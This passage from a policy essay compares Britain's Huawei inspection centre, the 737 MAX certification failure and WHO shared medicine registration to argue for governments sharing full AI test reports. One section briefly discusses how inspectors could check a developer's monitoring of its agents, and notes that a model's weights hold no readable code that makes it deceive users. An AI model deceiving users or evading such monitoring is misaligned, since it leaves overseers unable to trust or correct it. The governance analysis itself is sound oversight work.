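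Moving the centre to another company could solve that problem, but Huawei would still have to change its products. If it used general-purpose chips from other companies, it would have to fit them into equipment designed for its own chips, and the NCSC had little confidence, given Huawei's record, that it could do this safely. If it avoided American technology, it would need new tools for designing and making chips, which normally take decades to develop. The inspectors would then have to examine those unfamiliar tools as well as the equipment. The NCSC thought it would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to gain confidence in the new products.

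On 14 July 2020 it therefore advised operators not to buy 5G equipment affected by the new rule, because it could "no longer offer sufficient assurance" about the risks. It kept its assurance for equipment that operators already had. Because there was only one other large supplier of fibre equipment, it also continued to give assurance for new fibre equipment for a transitional period, even though it was unsure it could manage the risks.

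### Advice and politics

The government went further than the NCSC's advice. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament that operators must stop buying Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2020 and remove what they had by 2027 (Dowden, 2020, *2020 Statement on Huawei*). He based the purchasing ban on the NCSC's advice but presented the removal as a response to demands from members of Parliament. He estimated that these decisions and the limits set in January would together cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

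The government was already under political pressure over Huawei by July 2019, when the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament warned that the delay in deciding about the company was seriously damaging Britain's international relationships. *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment* (Meyer, 2020) described the ban as the government giving in to the United States and to many of its own MPs.

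The NCSC's technical reasons still seem genuine. In January it had supported a limited role for Huawei, despite years of bad inspection reports and strong American objections. In July it concluded that the risks of quickly removing all Huawei equipment from Britain's networks far outweighed those of keeping it, which an agency looking for an excuse for a ban is unlikely to have written. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, also attributed the new advice to the sanctions and not to any discovery about Huawei's security. Alan Woodward, a security professor quoted in the New Statesman, pointed out that the centre had already vetted the equipment that operators would now have to remove.

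But the technical reasons had a political cause. The United States imposed the sanctions to weaken Huawei, and the NCSC expected it to keep tightening them until they worked. The United States therefore influenced Britain both by lobbying its politicians and by changing the product its inspectors had to assess.

The centre survived, and in November 2020 it moved to a new company that was not on the blacklist, though Huawei still owned it indirectly. In 2022 the UK government announced in *Huawei legal notices issued* that 35 operators had received legal orders to remove Huawei equipment from public 5G networks by the end of 2027.

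### What an AI inspection could copy

A government could ask an AI developer for a similar arrangement, in which the developer pays but the state approves the staff and chooses what they examine. Huawei funded the centre, but the centre still found serious faults and the board published them. Such an arrangement protects auditors better than one in which the developer hires them directly and can redact their reports.

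The arrangement still left Britain dependent on Huawei's cooperation. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* records that Huawei's letter giving the director authority over the centre's money and staff expired on 20 December 2020, and that Huawei was late in replacing it. It also records that a contractual matter limited which products the NCSC could choose to inspect, although the choice was supposed to be entirely the NCSC's. Neither problem stopped the centre's work, but a company that wanted to obstruct its inspectors could use similar methods.

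Huawei accepted these terms because it wanted to sell to British operators. A state loses some of that bargaining power once it depends on the product, as Britain found with fibre equipment.

Britain would depend more on Washington with American AI models than it did with Huawei. The United States was a third country in Huawei's case, and Britain could still move the centre out of the blacklist's reach by changing its ownership. In 2026 Washington interrupted Britain's early access to AI models as the developers' home state, and no change of ownership in Britain could have restored that access.

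### Code can be read, but weights mostly can't

The inspectors in Banbury could search for an unsafe function, count how often it appeared and tell Huawei which lines to change. Nobody can do this with the weights of an AI model, which contain no line of code that makes the model deceive its users. An inspector with full access to the weights would still know much less about the model than the Banbury inspectors knew about a base station.

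Checking that the developer runs the same file that testers examined is easier with model weights than with Huawei's software in one respect. Weights are not compiled, so testers could compare the hashes of the two files instead of spending years rebuilding software, as the centre did. This would work only if the developer could prove which file its service uses.

A model's nearest equivalent to source code is its training data and the program that trained it. People can read both, though there is far too much data to read in full. But repeating the training probably wouldn't reproduce the weights exactly, so an inspector who found nothing suspicious in the data couldn't use a repeat run to confirm that the weights came from it. The centre had the same problem matching Huawei's source code to the software on its equipment, but standardising the developer's computers wouldn't solve it for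 a model.

However, much of the software around a model is ordinary code, including the programs that filter its answers, record what its agents do and alert staff to misbehaviour. A team like the one in Banbury could read that code, check that the same version was running, and search live records for examples it chose itself, as the NCSC did in Shanghai. The team could learn a good deal about whether a developer monitors its agents as it claims.

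Other countries could make only limited use of the British inspectors' findings. From 2018 to 2021 the board published its full analysis, without a confidential annex, so any government could read how poor Huawei's engineering was. But Huawei never gave the NCSC evidence for its claim that Britain's 5G base stations came from a global product line, so other governments could not tell whether their own equipment contained the code that the inspectors in Banbury had read.

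## Relying on another country's regulator: the Boeing 737 MAX

Few governments will inspect an AI company as closely as Britain inspected Huawei, and most will never test a frontier model before its release. They will instead accept the verdict of an authority that has tested it. Aviation has long worked this way. The country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft certifies it, and other countries "validate" the certificate by checking selected points and accepting the rest.

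Relying on another country's regulator usually works well. In October 2019 an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*. The report put the recent worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights and gave American certification much of the credit. A country with a handful of aviation engineers could hardly do better by checking each new aircraft from scratch.

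The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case in which relying on another country's regulator failed. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and flight-control software called MCAS contributed to both crashes. The European regulator had approved the aircraft two years earlier, but it had to begin its investigation of MCAS from basic principles.

### One opinion that looked like two

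Boeing applied to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) for certification in June 2012, and both approved the first MAX model in March 2017. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that an agreement between the EU and the United States governed how deeply EASA examined the design. Its staff concentrated on the main new features that others had pointed out to them, such as the engines, the electronically controlled spoilers and the cockpit displays. Nobody had adequately pointed out MCAS to them, "either as a novel or as a critical function".

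EASA's head, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the 2011 agreement had led to less and less European scrutiny of projects the FAA had approved, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). Each year without a disaster probably made the reduced scrutiny look more reasonable.

MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) can tilt the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's handling would not otherwise have fully met the regulations. The original version relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the air met the aircraft. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

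EASA relied on the FAA, which relied heavily on Boeing. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had at first let Boeing's delegates accept about 40% of the project's certification plans, and later handed over more. It had initially kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS, but then delegated those too. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people. The FAA office supervising it had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme.

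The panel criticised the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it, but did not object to delegation in general, which most aviation authorities practise. Boeing had designed the software for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive, but did not update the certification plans to describe the extension. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, which left out important assumptions and arrived too late to influence the design. MCAS was also removed from the draft of the pilots' operating manual, so the FAA board that assesses pilot training was not fully aware of it.

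Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but the information reached separate groups in fragments. The panel thought the technical staff would probably have demanded further analysis if they had known the details. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise and lower the nose. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegates, and layers of company procedure between them and the FAA's engineers. OpenAI's restrictions on Apollo Research's conversations with employees could have a similar effect.

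In 2018 the 737 MAX had both American and European approval, but on MCAS the two approvals amounted to one opinion, largely Boeing's. If two authorities each have an independent 5% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, the chance that both miss it is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the second accepts the first one's verdict, the chance stays at 5%, however many other countries do the same.

### Two crashes and the groundings

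On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta with 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators published their final report a year later. According to EASA's summary, they found that a sensor had given false readings, probably because it had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair. Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS movement as a "major" failure instead of a "hazardous" or "catastrophic" one, which allowed a less rigorous analysis.

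On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for stopping a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual. EASA adopted the order the same day, so it relied on the FAA for the remedy as well as for the certificate.

The second crash came on 10 March 2019, when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 went down about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the left angle-of-attack sensor had shown 74.5 degrees while the right showed 15.3. The flight recorder logged four automatic nose-down commands. The crew went through the checklist for a runaway stabiliser and switched off its electric control, but then could not move it with the manual wheel. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the wheel becomes harder to turn as speed rises and the stabiliser moves further out of position.

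China's regulator ordered its airlines to stop flying the 737-8 MAX on 11 March. On the same day the FAA told other countries' authorities that it was reviewing planned changes to MCAS, but it did not ground the aircraft. EASA suspended MAX flights in all 28 EU member states on 12 March, including flights by foreign airlines. Canada banned the aircraft from its airspace on 13 March, and the FAA issued its own ban the same day.

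China and Europe could act before the FAA because grounding an aircraft takes much less knowledge than certifying one. EASA cited the technical similarity between the two crashes, which it could see without fully understanding MCAS. Any government can likewise suspend its own use of an AI model after serious incidents. But an airliner crash is obvious, whereas Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it.

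### What Europe checked for itself

In 2019 the FAA invited foreign authorities to join a panel reviewing its original certification of the 737 MAX. Besides its chair, the panel had 28 members from the FAA, NASA and the authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. It met for a total of four weeks over about five months and spent two of those weeks on documents held by Boeing. It had no role in deciding when the aircraft could fly again.

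EASA wanted its own review before that decision. According to AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX*, the agency set four conditions within days of the grounding: a sufficient understanding of both accidents, mandatory design changes approved by EASA, an independent review of the wider design, and adequate pilot training.

EASA flew its own tests, ran simulator sessions, and audited both Boeing and the supplier of the flight-control computer. It found problems beyond MCAS. Damage to a single bundle of wires could have moved the stabiliser without any command, so Boeing had to separate the wires. In some simulated failures, EASA's pilots got different results from those in Boeing's documents. EASA also banned the MAX from a type of high-precision approach because the agency's simulator tests did not fully support Boeing's case for allowing it.

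Ky's statement that EASA "did not rely on others" for its tests was almost true. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that it relied partly on other authorities' tests for one failure case, because the pandemic had limited its pilots' access to Boeing's simulator. It also worked throughout with the FAA and the Canadian and Brazilian regulators, which is sensible and doesn't make its conclusions less independent.

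The FAA published its final approval on 20 November 2020. Business Traveler USA's *Regulators Clear 737 Max for Return to Europe’s Skies* (2021) reports that Brazil and Canada also cleared the aircraft before Europe did. EASA followed on 27 January 2021, more than 22 months after grounding the fleet. Ky announced that EASA would now judge American aircraft more independently.

EASA could insist on this because it had test pilots and engineers, and because Boeing needed the European market. Zambia has neither advantage, and an AI model would be out of use before a 22-month review of it ended.

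### Medicines: sending the report along with the verdict

Small medicines regulators have an alternative to accepting a verdict or repeating the work. Under the World Health Organization's Collaborative Registration Procedure, they can read the full reports of whoever assessed a medicine first. In one branch of the procedure that is the WHO itself, which "prequalifies" medicines for United Nations purchasing. In the other it is a well-resourced regulator such as the European Medicines Agency. The rules for the first branch, which WHO (2016) published, work like this:

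1. The manufacturer applies to the national regulator with the same technical file that the WHO assessed, and signs a consent form.
2. Within 30 days the WHO puts its assessment and inspection reports, and any laboratory results, on a restricted website.
3. Normally no more than three named contacts at the regulator have access to the site. They may share the reports only with colleagues who need them and have accepted the same duty of confidentiality.
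4. The regulator checks that the product is the same one. It can then concentrate on local questions, such as whether the medicine will keep in the country's climate. It can also send questions to the WHO.
5. It decides for itself within 90 calendar days. It then has 30 days to tell the WHO what it decided and explain any departure from the WHO's conclusions.

The time limit is paused while the manufacturer supplies missing data. In the second branch, regulators have 90 working days, or about 18 weeks (Roldão Santos, 2025, *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance*). According to the slides, the first regulator's reports arrive unredacted.

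By December 2025, 69 countries and the Caribbean Community were taking part in the procedure, according to allAfrica's *Lenacapavir Approved in Zambia and Zimbabwe in Record Time Through WHO Collaborative* (2025). WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026) reports 198 new registrations in 2025 and 1,712 in total. Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* gives a median of 90 days to register a medicine this way, compared with about two years otherwise. In the second branch, the median in 2025 was 111 working days, including time the companies took.

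The fastest well-known case is the approval of lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV. The European Medicines Agency completed its assessment in July 2025. Zambia approved the drug on 4 November after reviewing it for 12 working days, and Zimbabwe approved it soon afterwards, after a review of 18 working days.

### Did Zambia decide for itself?

Nobody can reanalyse the trials of a new drug in 12 working days, so Zambia must have accepted most of the European conclusions. But experts from Zambia, Zimbabwe, Kenya and five other countries outside the EU had taken part in the European assessment. Zambia's regulator could also look up the evidence on any point that worried it. EASA could not do this with MCAS in 2017 because it didn't know there was anything to look up.

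Regulators with the same evidence act differently. In East Africa, six authorities review some applications jointly and then register the products separately. Of 15 such applications, Tanzania had registered all, Kenya 13, Uganda seven and Burundi one, according to *Harmonization of medical products regulation*. Some of the gaps may reflect slow offices more than disagreement. In a separate pilot, 19 countries received the same evidence for a new use of a cancer drug, and 15 had approved it by May 2025. Shared evidence only saves time if the receiving office has a procedure for using it. Oman took a week instead of its usual eight months, but Nigeria took seven months instead of its usual three (*Accelerating Global Access for Indication Extension Through Regulatory Reliance Pilot*).

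The evidence one regulator passes to another also has to be good. If EASA had received the FAA's whole file on the MAX, it would have read outdated and scattered descriptions of MCAS. It might have noticed the gaps, or noticed that the FAA had never seen the assumptions behind Boeing's hazard analysis. But the file would have contained no independent assessment of MCAS, because the FAA had been unable to make one.

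### What readers of British and American AI tests get

The published findings of British or American AI testers give a government more than a certificate. Britain's institute publishes success rates, the number of runs, their cost and some of the test's weaknesses. It does not publish its secret tasks, the full transcripts or everything the developer told it in confidence. Private auditors' reports have similar gaps.

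The missing material can change what a result means. In the network's joint hacking tests, for example, some of the failures involved bugs in the test computers. A Kenyan official who sees only a low score can't tell whether the model is weak or the test was broken, but the transcripts might show which.

An agreement to share full reports could borrow most of its terms from medicine:

| | Medicines, under the WHO's 2016 rules | AI test reports |
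|---|---|---|
| Consent | The manufacturer signs for each product and country | The developer signs, and its home state agrees not to block the exchange |
| Contents | Full assessment, inspection and laboratory results | Instructions, settings, budgets, transcripts, failed runs, and any access the developer refused |
| Who did the work | The WHO's own assessors and inspectors | A list of which evidence the testers produced and which they took from the developer |
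| Same product | Same file, manufacturing chain and specifications | Hashes of the weights, plus the versions of filters and hidden instructions |
| Readers | Named contacts and colleagues bound by confidentiality | The same, with the most dangerous details available only in the testers' own offices |
| Questions | The WHO explains its findings on request | The testers answer, and pass on questions to the developer |
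| Later changes | The manufacturer reports changes within 30 days of WHO approval; the WHO announces withdrawals | Notice of each new version, and of any error found in the tests |

The line stating who did the work is there because of the 737 MAX case. Without it, a reader could mistake a developer's own results for the testers', as Europe's regulator in effect did with Boeing's analysis of MCAS.

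The medicines deadline is too slow for AI. Britain published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December 2026. If Kenya had received the full report that day and taken 90 working days, it would have decided in April 2027, and OpenAI might have replaced the model by then. Kenya would do better to decide within a week or two whether to keep the model out of hospitals and power stations, and make a fuller decision later.

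Under one WHO rule, a manufacturer can leave the procedure at any time, and the national regulator must then stop using the information it received. Copying this rule would be dangerous because an AI developer could use it to take back an embarrassing report. The agreement should let governments keep relying on reports they already have.

Developers would also have less reason than drug companies to consent. A drug company generally can't sell a medicine in Zambia until Zambia registers it, so it may accept losing some confidentiality in return for faster registration. An AI company can already offer its model in most countries without anyone's approval. Governments would have to create the incentive, most easily by refusing to buy a model for public services until they had read the report. The US government asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from Britain's institute,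 so it might well object to the institute's full reports being sent to twenty other governments.

### Can reports be shared without common standards?

The main objection is that medicine has settled standards and AI testing doesn't. Drug companies submit their evidence in a common format, and inspectors in different countries look for the same things in a factory. The WHO also assesses regulators, and by the end of 2025 it had listed 41 authorities in 38 countries whose work others could rely on. No such list exists for AI testers. Their international network has only begun to write common guidance, and three of its members once got quite different scores for the same model on the same reading test. A Zambian official knows roughly what a European inspection report means, but may not know whether a 30% success rate at hacking is alarming.

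This is a strong objection to automatically accepting another country's verdicts on AI, but a weaker one to sharing full reports, because readers most need the details when there is no agreed way to run the test. The institutes could make sense of the three reading scores only after comparing the instructions they had given the model. Sharing might also help to produce standards. The WHO, for example, uses its reports to train national regulators' staff and improves its own work with their comments.

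Standards won't remove another difference between drug trials and AI tests. Reading how a drug trial worked doesn't spoil the trial, but a leaked set of test questions may be useless for testing the next model. Testers could share the questions they have retired and describe the rest, but a foreign government would still have to trust them about the questions it hasn't seen.

Aviation had plenty of standards, and one of them helped the MAX get certified. FAA guidance for test flights often assumed that a pilot would need one second to notice a failure and three more to react. Boeing used those four seconds as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, or only about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which a pilot should be able to correct. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no study to support the guidance. The three-second figure dated back decades, to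 a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly, and research with airline pilots had found much longer reaction times even for failures they expected. An authority could have asked where the four-second assumption came from if it had seen it, but would have had no reason to object if it knew only that Boeing had met the standard.
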